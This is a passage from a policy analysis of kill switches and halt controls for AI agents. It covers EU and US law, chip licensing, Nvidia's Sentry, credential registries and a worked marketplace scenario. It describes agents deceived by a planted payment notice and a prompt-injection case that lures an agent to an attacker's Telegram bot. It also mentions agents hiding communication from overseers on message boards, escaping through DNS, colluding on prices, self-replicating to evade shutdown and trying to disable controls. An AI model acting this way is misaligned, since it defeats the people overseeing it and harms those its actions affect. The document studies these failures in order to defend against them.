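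Companies don't have to meet these requirements yet. The EU has postponed most of its high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The marketplace's buying agents would probably not count as high-risk even then, since buying ordinary stock isn't on the list.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Most agents run on such models. The Commission can also require milder measures, such as reducing a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed. It may first open a structured dialogue with the provider and make the provider's commitments binding. A provider that refuses a required measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide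 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This is a product-safety power, poorly suited to emergencies. It could help with a model that keeps causing trouble for months after its provider has heard the complaints, but an evaluation followed by a dialogue would take far longer than any outbreak in the marketplace. The power would also do little about a model that its developer uses only internally, because there is nothing to withdraw from the market.

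### Duties of automated trading firms

Firms that trade with software have been legally required for years to block certain orders. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to check orders automatically before they go out and block any that exceed preset credit limits, have implausible prices or sizes, or look like duplicates. The broker must generally keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, even when a client's software generates the orders. Its chief executive must certify the controls every year.

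The SEC's market access rule doesn't mention a kill switch, but a broker that follows it should need one less often. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, which paid a $12 million penalty over its 2012 failure. The penalty was small compared with the $460 million Knight had already lost, so the rule is useful mainly because it makes brokers install checks before a failure.

EU law requires a kill switch for algorithmic trading. An investment firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses, and it must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. It must also monitor its trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event. Trading venues must have their own kill function, partly so that they can cancel a member's orders when the member's systems have failed.

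The EU's kill function cancels waiting orders, so copying it into a law on AI agents wouldn't prevent most of the harm. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, only 1 of 76 preventable harmful actions was in a queue. An equivalent duty for an agent's operator would have to cover work that hasn't started yet, including work that other agents are about to do. The requirement to link every order to an algorithm and a client is worth copying, because a firm whose 25 agents share one login can't stop just one of them.

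The US rule carries over better. It makes a gatekeeper responsible for checking orders produced by somebody else's software, however reliable that software is. In the marketplace, a similar rule could require whoever sends payments to the bank to enforce limits on new payees. Those limits would apply even if an agent had been deceived. But brokers are easy to identify and punish because they need a licence and an exchange connection. Agents can pay, write and run code through thousands of services, many of which have no licensed gatekeeper.

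### Guidance that nobody has to follow

Singapore's government published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to assess risks before deployment, restrict what each agent can access, give agents traceable identities, and require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends having ways to take a malfunctioning agent offline and limit what it can affect. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

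The same year, six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US issued joint guidance on adopting agentic AI. It recommends starting with low-risk tasks, granting agents as little access as possible, and assuming they may behave unexpectedly. It prioritises containment and the ability to reverse actions over efficiency. Like the practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, it is not binding, but it is aimed mainly at organisations that deploy agents rather than those that train them.

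Voluntary guidance can still have legal effects. A large customer can write it into a contract, and a court deciding whether an operator was negligent may consider the official advice at the time. Congress may request more guidance. WLRN reports that two House members have announced a Stop Rogue AI Act, which would ask NIST to develop ways to discover and control agents.

Guidance suits a field where good practice changes every few months. But firms save money by ignoring it, and in the marketplace one careless firm can restart the outbreak for the other 39.

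### Whether officials should be able to order a halt

The best reason for giving officials this power is that a developer may be unwilling to act. A developer loses revenue and customers by taking a model offline, while outsiders suffer much of the harm from leaving it running. Officials could also combine reports from several developers and notice patterns that no single developer could see. Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that the government needs clear authority to shut down systems that could cause catastrophic harm.

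An order under the AI Kill Switch Act applies only to the company whose system was involved. Its competitors could keep operating, so a developer would still fear losing customers to them.

Officials would almost always be too slow to stop a fast incident. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to solve cyber intrusions immediately. A company could take 15 days to report an incident, whereas every agent in the marketplace is following the false notice after 80 minutes. But some incidents develop slowly. OpenAI's agents used hidden message boards for months before the July attack, so the government would have had plenty of time to issue an order if officials had known.

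The same article describes the bill as a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. That is hard to reconcile with the draft's date of July 13, three days before Hugging Face made the attack public. Thierer's other worry seems stronger. He expects companies to do no more than meet the government's minimum standard, when they might otherwise have competed on safety. A rule that requires a switch, but doesn't specify how quickly it must stop an agent or require drills, could easily become that kind of minimum.

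A judge gives a developer an independent hearing, but preparing evidence for one takes time. A DHS order is faster but offers less due process, because the Secretary who issued it also decides whether to reconsider it. One compromise would be an order that takes effect immediately and lapses after three days unless a judge extends it. This would allow a quick response to a real emergency while limiting how long a mistaken order could last.

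A halt can also hurt people uninvolved in the incident. IT Brew notes that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it, and that when the model is built into business software, it is unclear whether the vendor or the customer should make the decision. The AI Kill Switch Act requires DHS to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but the bill only requires the action in an order from the Secretary to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. It should also require a comparison with the harm the halt would cause, as Gruetzemacher suggests for large shutdowns.

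The risk of political misuse depends on how easily an official can find a legal ground for an order. The bill makes this fairly easy, because concealing a single action from a monitor counts as a covered incident. Almost any large developer will have had such an incident, so a hostile administration could choose a developer to target and then look for an incident to justify the order. The report to Congress and the appeals court provide some protection, but both come after the order. Requiring a minimum level of actual or imminent damage for every kind of order would provide more protection.

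Finally, an order works only on systems that somebody can switch off. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and its developer can't stop those copies. A government can't easily compel an operator in another country either. Suppose ten of the forty firms run downloaded models, and at minute 60 the government stops the hosted model that the other thirty use. If the deceived agents are spread evenly, 80 of them keep running, and the notice could reach all 250 remaining agents in about 16 minutes.

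The power is therefore worth having only when an incident is slow or repeated, a known company hosts the model, and that company has refused to act. A law that gave officials the power in those cases, with a damage threshold and quick review by a judge, would achieve almost everything the broader bill could.

### Legal cover for stopping other people's agents

In most incidents a private company will have to act first, and it may be stopping agents that belong to someone else. The AI Kill Switch Act gives such a company no protection from lawsuits. A developer that halts a model on the Secretary's order can at least tell its customers that the law left it no choice. If it halts the same model a day earlier, on its own judgement, it has a weaker defence, and so it has a reason to wait for the order.

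The marketplace has a similar problem. Suppose that at minute 30 it isn't sure whether the alarm is real. Waiting another half-hour would cost the firms $56,000 if it is. Halting all 1,000 agents for that half-hour delays 3,000 purchases, and if 10% of them fall through at a loss of $10 each, the halt costs $3,000. For the firms as a group, halting is worthwhile if the chance of a real outbreak is above

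3,000 / 56,000 ≈ 5%.

But if the marketplace has to pay the $3,000 when it is wrong and pays none of the theft losses when it waits, it is better off waiting, however strong the evidence is.

A marketplace can reserve the right to suspend agents in its terms, and most online services already do something similar. But those terms don't bind outsiders, such as a seller who lost a large order, and a suspended firm can still argue that the facts didn't justify using them. A 1996 provision of US law also protects online services that in good faith restrict access to material they find objectionable. Congress wrote it with offensive content in mind, and it is unclear whether a court would apply it to an agent's purchases.

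Companies have even less legal protection when they act outside their own systems. Hugging Face could block OpenAI's agents on its own servers, but US computer-crime law prohibits accessing another company's machines without authorisation. The law has no general exception for self-defence. A victim that wants the agents themselves stopped has to find their operator and persuade it to act.

The UK law on suspicious bank transfers is a useful model. It lets a bank delay a transfer but makes the bank cover any interest or charges the delay causes its customer. The bank knows what it may do, for how long, and roughly what a mistake will cost. A similar rule for agents could protect a platform or developer that halts them in good faith and on recorded evidence, if it stops no more than necessary and tells the owners promptly. The protection would have to expire after a day or two, because otherwise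 a platform could use it to keep a competitor's agents offline.

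## Choosing who holds the controls

Legal protection for stopping someone else's agents helps an organisation only if it can stop them. Seven kinds of organisation could hold some of the controls: the model developer, the operator, the platform, the identity provider that issues agents' credentials, the payment firm, the supplier of computing power and the regulator. The table compares typical organisations of each kind on six tests, based on judgement rather than measurement.

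| Holder | What it sees | Whom it reaches | Speed | Precision | Gain or loss from acting | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Text entering and leaving its model | Every agent on its hosted model | Seconds to minutes | One request, one account or the whole model | Loses sales, but may face lawsuits if it waits | Terms of service |
| Operator | Its own agents' records | Its own agents | Seconds, if it has prepared | One agent | Limits its own losses but gains little from protecting others | Ownership |
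| Platform | Payments and messages on the platform | Every agent there | Seconds | One account or payee | Loses fees and bears little of the theft | Terms of participation |
| Identity provider | Credentials it has issued, and some uses of them | Every service that checks them | Seconds, or until the credential expires | One agent, if each has its own credential | Gains little and takes the blame for mistakes | Contract, or law if registration is compulsory |
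| Payment firm | Payees, amounts and times | Money in its own system | Seconds before a payment is final | One payee or account | Depends on who bears fraud losses | Contract and payment rules |
| Cloud or chip maker | Computing load and network traffic | Machines it rents out, or chips with built-in controls | Milliseconds to hours | Usually one customer or machine | Loses customers | Rental contract, but little after selling a chip |
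| Regulator | Mostly what companies report | Known companies in its territory | Hours to days | Whatever its order names | Risks blame whether or not it acts | Statute |

### Why no holder does well on every test

The organisation that sees the harm may know nothing about its cause. By minute 30 of the outbreak, the thief has received 35 payments. If the forty firms use eight banks, each bank has sent four or five of them. Only the thief's own bank has seen all 35, and none of the banks has seen the false notice. The developer's model has processed the notice many times, but the developer has no reason to pick it out from millions of other requests until someone reports it.

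Some payment firms can now tell when the buyer is an agent. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, gives this information to the seller and the banks on both sides. A bank could use it to set lower limits for agents than for people, but the information doesn't show whether someone has deceived the agent.

Speed depends partly on whether an order reaches the place where the agent acts. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a buying agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. An identity provider has the same problem with any service that checks a credential once and then trusts it.

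Even with legal protection for a mistaken halt, the marketplace would have a financial reason to wait. Suppose it earns a 2% fee on each purchase. If it halts all purchases for half an hour from minute 30, and 10% of the 3,000 delayed purchases fall through, it loses

300 × $200 × 0.02 = $1,200.

If the marketplace does nothing, the thief takes another $56,000 from the firms, and the marketplace collects $1,120 in fees on those payments. It is therefore $2,320 better off waiting than halting, even if it is certain that the outbreak is real. It would prefer to halt if it were liable for just over 4% of the theft losses.

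An operator can also profit from harm to others. Sellers' agents may learn to keep prices high by watching each other's prices, without instruction or communication. The sellers earn more at their customers' expense, so they have little reason to stop their agents. Reid and colleagues suggest that the marketplace look for matching price rises and automatically suspend the agents responsible.

A developer loses revenue when it cuts off customers, but waiting to do so is becoming riskier. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over incidents that included the attack on Hugging Face.

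### The false notice at minute 30

Suppose each of the forty firms has one deceived agent at minute 30. A firm that stops all 25 of its agents stops one deceived agent and 24 honest ones. If the marketplace stops all 1,000 agents, it stops 40 deceived agents and 960 honest ones. Both switches stop 24 honest agents for every deceived one, so the firm's smaller switch is no more precise than the marketplace's. Firm-level switches would be more precise if the deceived agents were concentrated in a few firms. For example, if all 40 worked for two firms, stopping every agent at those firms would stop only ten honest ones.

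The firms also have to act together. If only half of them stop their agents, the number of deceived agents falls to 20 but returns to 40 within ten minutes.

The thief's bank can do better without knowing which agents are compromised. Freezing one account stops the $8,000 that would be diverted in the next interval and delays no honest purchases. But the notice would keep spreading, and by minute 80 all 1,000 agents would be trying to pay the frozen account, stalling $200,000 of purchases every ten minutes.

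Taking the model offline, the developer's broadest switch, is far too broad here. If a million agents run on the model, this would stop nearly 25,000 harmless agents for each deceived one, most of them outside the marketplace. The developer could more precisely refuse any request that contains the thief's account number, which would also catch deceived agents on other marketplaces. This would miss any agent on another developer's model, and any agent whose payment software reads the number from a stored list without passing it through the model.

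The best response therefore needs several parties to hold controls. The thief's bank freezes the account, the marketplace deletes the notice from its inboxes, and each firm cleans its own agents' memory and supplier lists. The developer and the regulator act only if one of the others refuses or can't.

### What a halt across platforms lacks

Reid and colleagues find that an organisation controls a smaller share of agents at each successive tier of their three-tier governance model. A firm with 25 agents controls every agent in its own internal system, 2.5% of those in the marketplace, and an unknown, probably tiny share of those on the open internet.

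No one on the open internet has the authority to issue identities to every agent or to enforce a shutdown across different organisations' systems. No single platform connects all the agents either, so no one can see the whole population as a marketplace operator can.

The individual methods for a wider halt already exist. Stock exchanges halt together, software registries withdraw bad releases, and computer emergency response teams share warnings about cyberattacks. According to Reid and colleagues, coordination between them is missing. Halts have to work across platforms, and registries that no single company runs have to roll back together. Companies also need a forum for joint decisions and legal protection for acting on them. When the study came out in August 2026, no standards body had brought the operators together to arrange any of this.

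Suppose two public supplier directories copy entries from each other, and the thief has put his account number in both. If one directory restores yesterday's version and the other doesn't, the false entry returns the next time they synchronise. Agents from any marketplace that uses either directory can then pick it up again.

Poor coordination is expensive even between companies that want to help. Suppose the same outbreak starts on three marketplaces at once, but only one has a circuit breaker. If that marketplace warns the others at minute 30 and all three immediately hold payments to the account, the losses total $21,000. If the warning takes half an hour because nobody knows whom to call, the losses are

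$7,000 + 2 × $63,000 = $133,000.

A useful first step would be an agreed format for warnings, with fields for the suspicious account, the evidence, an expiry time and the sender's signature. Each platform could then decide for itself whether to act, so no platform would need authority over the others.

The Open Secure AI Alliance is one possible venue for agreeing such a format. Nvidia initiated the alliance, which has more than 120 member organisations and is governed by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Blycha and colleagues suggest standardising one of their own protocols there. However, a voluntary alliance can't bind companies that don't join.

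### Controls built into chips

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid operating licence. If the licence lapsed, the chip would stop, regardless of who owned it or what model it was running. Stopping an agent this way would not require the operator's cooperation or finding the agent's software. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist. CNAS says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate.

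Refusing to renew a chip's licence doesn't stop the chip until its current licence expires, the same drawback as waiting for an access token to expire. With 24-hour licences, an order to stop a chip takes effect after 12 hours on average. Hourly licences shorten the delay, but an outage of more than an hour at the licensing authority stops every chip. The method also takes years to cover most chips. If data centres replace a fifth of their chips each year with ones that have the mechanism, 60% still lack it after two years.

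Chip licensing seems best suited to cases where the owner of a large computing cluster refuses to shut down something dangerous. It is a poor way to stop 40 deceived buying agents because, like any switch on shared hardware, it would also stop other work running there.

Nvidia's Sentry, announced in September 2026, is a much narrower hardware control. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes it as part of a platform that organisations use to keep agents within set limits. A program called OpenShell runs each agent in an isolated environment and controls its access to files and networks. Sentry monitors the agent from a separate processor, BlueField-4. In one of Nvidia's system designs, this processor is on the path between the agent and its model. If an agent tries to cross its software boundary, Sentry can quarantine and stop it.

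The separation is valuable because an agent that takes over the main processor doesn't automatically control the monitor. According to Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, OpenShell permits nothing by default, and Nvidia says Sentry acts within milliseconds. A default ban might have blocked the DNS route that OpenAI's agent used in September if nobody had added a general exception for DNS.

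Neither program would detect most of the diverted payments. A deceived agent makes them with a payment tool its operator has allowed it to use and doesn't try to escape, so Sentry could let all 315 payments through even if it reacts to boundary violations in milliseconds. The firm would still need to check payees in its payment software.

Coverage is also limited because Sentry requires supported hardware and customers choose which parts of the safety platform to deploy. NVIDIA says that every compute and storage system in its Vera Rubin platform includes BlueField-4 processors, so new data centres built on that platform will have the necessary processor.

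### Revoking an agent's authority through a registry

Blycha and colleagues propose withdrawing an agent's legal authority to act, which doesn't require access to the computer it runs on. Under their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, each agent has an entry in a registry that links it to a legally responsible person or company. Its credentials state what it may do, and software at each participating organisation checks them before every act. Revocation has five steps:

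1. A trigger occurs, such as an instruction from the responsible company, a breach of contract or a decision by an authority with power over the agent.
2. The system that holds the agent's legal status sends the revocation to the software that checks the agent's actions.
3. Every credential derived from the revoked one becomes invalid, including those of agents to which it delegated work.
4. Other organisations' software receives the revocation and refuses to deal with the agent.
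5. The registry records the revocation.

An organisation that misses the message in the fourth step can still rely on the credential until it expires, so the credential's lifetime sets the longest possible delay.

Under this design, one order covers all the agents further down a chain of delegation. The firms could also take a milder step than revocation and remove all 1,000 agents' authority to pay new accounts, without having to work out which 40 were compromised. The system records when an agent's authority ended and when the agent stopped, so the firms can measure stop latency. A company may remain legally bound by deals that its agent makes after revocation with people who haven't heard about the revocation, so faster notice also reduces the company's liability.

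However, relying on the other party to refuse would not work in the marketplace, because that party is the thief, who will accept money from an agent with a revoked credential. The registry would prevent the loss only if the bank also checked the agent's authority before sending each payment.

Reid and colleagues identify two wider obstacles to any such system. First, nobody can reliably broadcast that a credential is no longer valid without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check it. Current decentralised systems use short expiry times instead, which don't suit agents that run for long periods. Second, no issuer is widely trusted. Let's Encrypt solved a similar problem for websites with a free, automated service that issues certificates browsers can use to verify sites, but nobody provides an equivalent for agents.

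Blycha and colleagues have not yet written the detailed specification for how an agent presents its authority to others. They list empirical validation and a formal threat model among the open questions, so we don't know how fast revocation would be in practice or how well it would withstand an attack.

### Local control by operators

The least ambitious proposal is for each organisation to control its own agents and keep other people's agents out. Rebholz, who compared a universal switch to shutting down the internet, recommends this approach in IT Brew. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert suggests listing all of a firm's agents, dividing them into small groups and giving each workload its own identity. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, another security company, would give each agent permissions for a specific task and credentials that expire, so that no agent runs indefinitely.

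Smaller groups would make the firms' switches more precise. If each firm divided its 25 agents into five groups with separate credentials, stopping one deceived agent would also stop only four honest ones instead of 24. Some commercial products, including MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, already let a customer choose how much to stop. According to Axios, MuleSoft's switch works by blocking the credentials an agent needs.

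With local control, firms can start immediately using tools their cloud providers already offer, and a mistaken stop affects only one firm. But local control is only as reliable as the least careful operator. It also relies on operators to act when the harm falls on someone else, and the sellers whose agents keep prices high would probably not stop them.

### Market operators as gatekeepers

A marketplace can correct some of these weaknesses by making controls a condition of entry. Reid and colleagues recommend terms that require members to report incidents, share monitoring data and take part in joint tests. The marketplace then adds its own automatic responses, from rate limits to a full pause. This would bring the forty firms' separate controls close to a single system, and the marketplace could suspend any firm that failed to take part.

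The gatekeeper can control only what happens on its own platform, and agents can be led off it. Researchers at Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent set up a new chat connection and accept messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram, a messaging service. A marketplace would not see that conversation. Firms that dislike strict rules can also move to a marketplace with weaker ones, unless their banks or suppliers insist on similar conditions everywhere.

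### Agents on downloaded models and private machines

All these proposals are weaker against an operator that runs an open-weight model, because the model's developer can't switch off downloaded copies. If the operator also owns the machines, no cloud company can stop it by closing an account.

| Control | Open-weight model on rented machines | Open-weight model on the operator's own machines |
|---|---|---|
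| Developer's switch | Doesn't work | Doesn't work |
| Chip licence | Works if the chips support it, but may stop other customers | Works if the chips support it and the owner can't disable it |
| Nvidia's Sentry | Works if the cloud company or customer has enabled it | Works if the owner has installed it |
| Registry revocation | Blocks dealings with organisations that check | Blocks dealings with organisations that check |
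| Operator's own controls | Work if the operator cooperates | Work if the operator cooperates |
| Marketplace or payment controls | Block activity on that platform or payment system | Block activity on that platform or payment system |

Controls close to the agent's effects depend least on the model or machine. A bank can freeze the thief's account whether the buying agents run on a hosted model or on a home computer. This is a strong reason to make the payment system the main defence for agents that spend money.

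Controls on credentials and payments help much less with agents that don't need anyone's permission to cause harm. An agent that breaks into a server doesn't present a credential or make a payment. Defenders then have to rely on the target's own security, on cloud and network companies, and perhaps on hardware controls. The best place for a control therefore depends on the type of harm, and a rule written for agents that make purchases may be nearly useless against agents that hack.

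Self-hosted agents also lack an obvious source of identity. A commercial platform can issue credentials to the agents it runs, but Reid and colleagues point out that it has no incentive to issue them to agents it doesn't control. One person can also create many agents. Security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 agents each. If a platform suspends such agents one by one, their owner can use the others. Suspending the owner would work better, but the platform needs to know who the owner is.

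The hardest case is an agent that copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown. Reid and colleagues conclude that nobody could enforce a shutdown across a population of such agents in an open environment. They suggest that operators cap the agents' numbers, resources and total spending in advance, or use a model that can't replicate. Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic publication from October 2026 on whether models could replicate without access to a data centre. If they can, controls held by cloud companies would miss some of the copies.

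Under Blycha and colleagues' architecture, an unauthorised copy has no valid credential, so there is nothing to revoke. Participating organisations would refuse to deal with it, but it would keep running and could still use services that don't check credentials. Their refusal might gradually deprive it of money and computing power, but wouldn't stop an attack already under way.

### Misuse of the switch

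Whoever holds a control that can stop any agent could use it against useful agents as well as harmful ones. If banks and public agencies accepted only registered agents, the registry's operator could shut a firm out of much of the economy. In Blycha and colleagues' design, the registrar also refuses new registrations from people whose agents have had their authority revoked. This prevents offenders from returning under another name, but it would also make a wrongful revocation very damaging.

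Blycha and colleagues recognise the danger of leaving such records with a foreign company. They recommend a registry that the state runs or accredits, with legal duties of independence, and open protocols that let a country replace the software. This makes the country less dependent on a vendor but gives the state more power. Chip licensing raises the same problem internationally, because a government that controlled the licences could switch off computing power in another country during a trade dispute.

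Private holders can also misuse their controls, for instance by keeping a competitor's agents offline. Such misuse would be riskier for the holder if an outsider reviewed each suspension within a day.

The switch is also a target for attackers. Someone who stole the marketplace's halt authority could hold up $1.2 million of purchases an hour. Another attacker might block stop orders so that compromised agents could continue. Short-lived credentials give some protection against blocked stop orders, because agents lose access if nobody renews them, but they also mean that an attacker who takes the renewal service offline can stop every agent.

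Agents themselves might try to disable the controls. MuleSoft says its stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but outside testing is more informative than a company's own claim. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic had patched only some of them when Axios reported on the exercise.

A dishonest registrar could also quietly withhold a revocation. In Blycha and colleagues' design, signed and linked records make later alterations detectable, but outside tests can't show that a registry publishes every record it holds. To guard against withheld revocations, participating organisations could have the responsible company send them each revocation directly as well.

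### How many people should have to agree

One way to limit misuse is to require more than one holder to approve a broad halt. Suppose three organisations share the power to halt the whole marketplace. In a given year, each has a 1% chance of wrongly ordering a halt, whether through error, pressure or stolen credentials. In a real emergency, each has a 10% chance of failing to respond in time. If these events are independent, the results are:

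| Approval needed | Chance of a wrongful halt in a year | Chance of no halt in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation, with no substitute | 1% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 27% |

Requiring two of three holders to approve a full halt is a good compromise. It makes a wrongful halt much less likely than with a single holder, and a missed emergency less likely too. But waiting ten minutes for the second approval at minute 30 would let the thief take another $8,000.

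The marketplace can avoid most of that loss by letting each holder take narrow, temporary steps on its own. The bank could freeze a suspicious payee for an hour, the marketplace could block a message or suspend an account, and each firm could stop any of its own agents. Halting all 1,000 agents would need approval from any two of the marketplace, the bank and an emergency officer chosen by the forty firms. The developer would act on individual accounts or requests when one of them asked, and take a whole model offline only if the harm extended well beyond the marketplace.

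The three organisations should use separate login systems and approve a halt from separate devices. If they shared an identity provider, an attacker who compromised it could supply two approvals, and an outage could prevent all three from responding.
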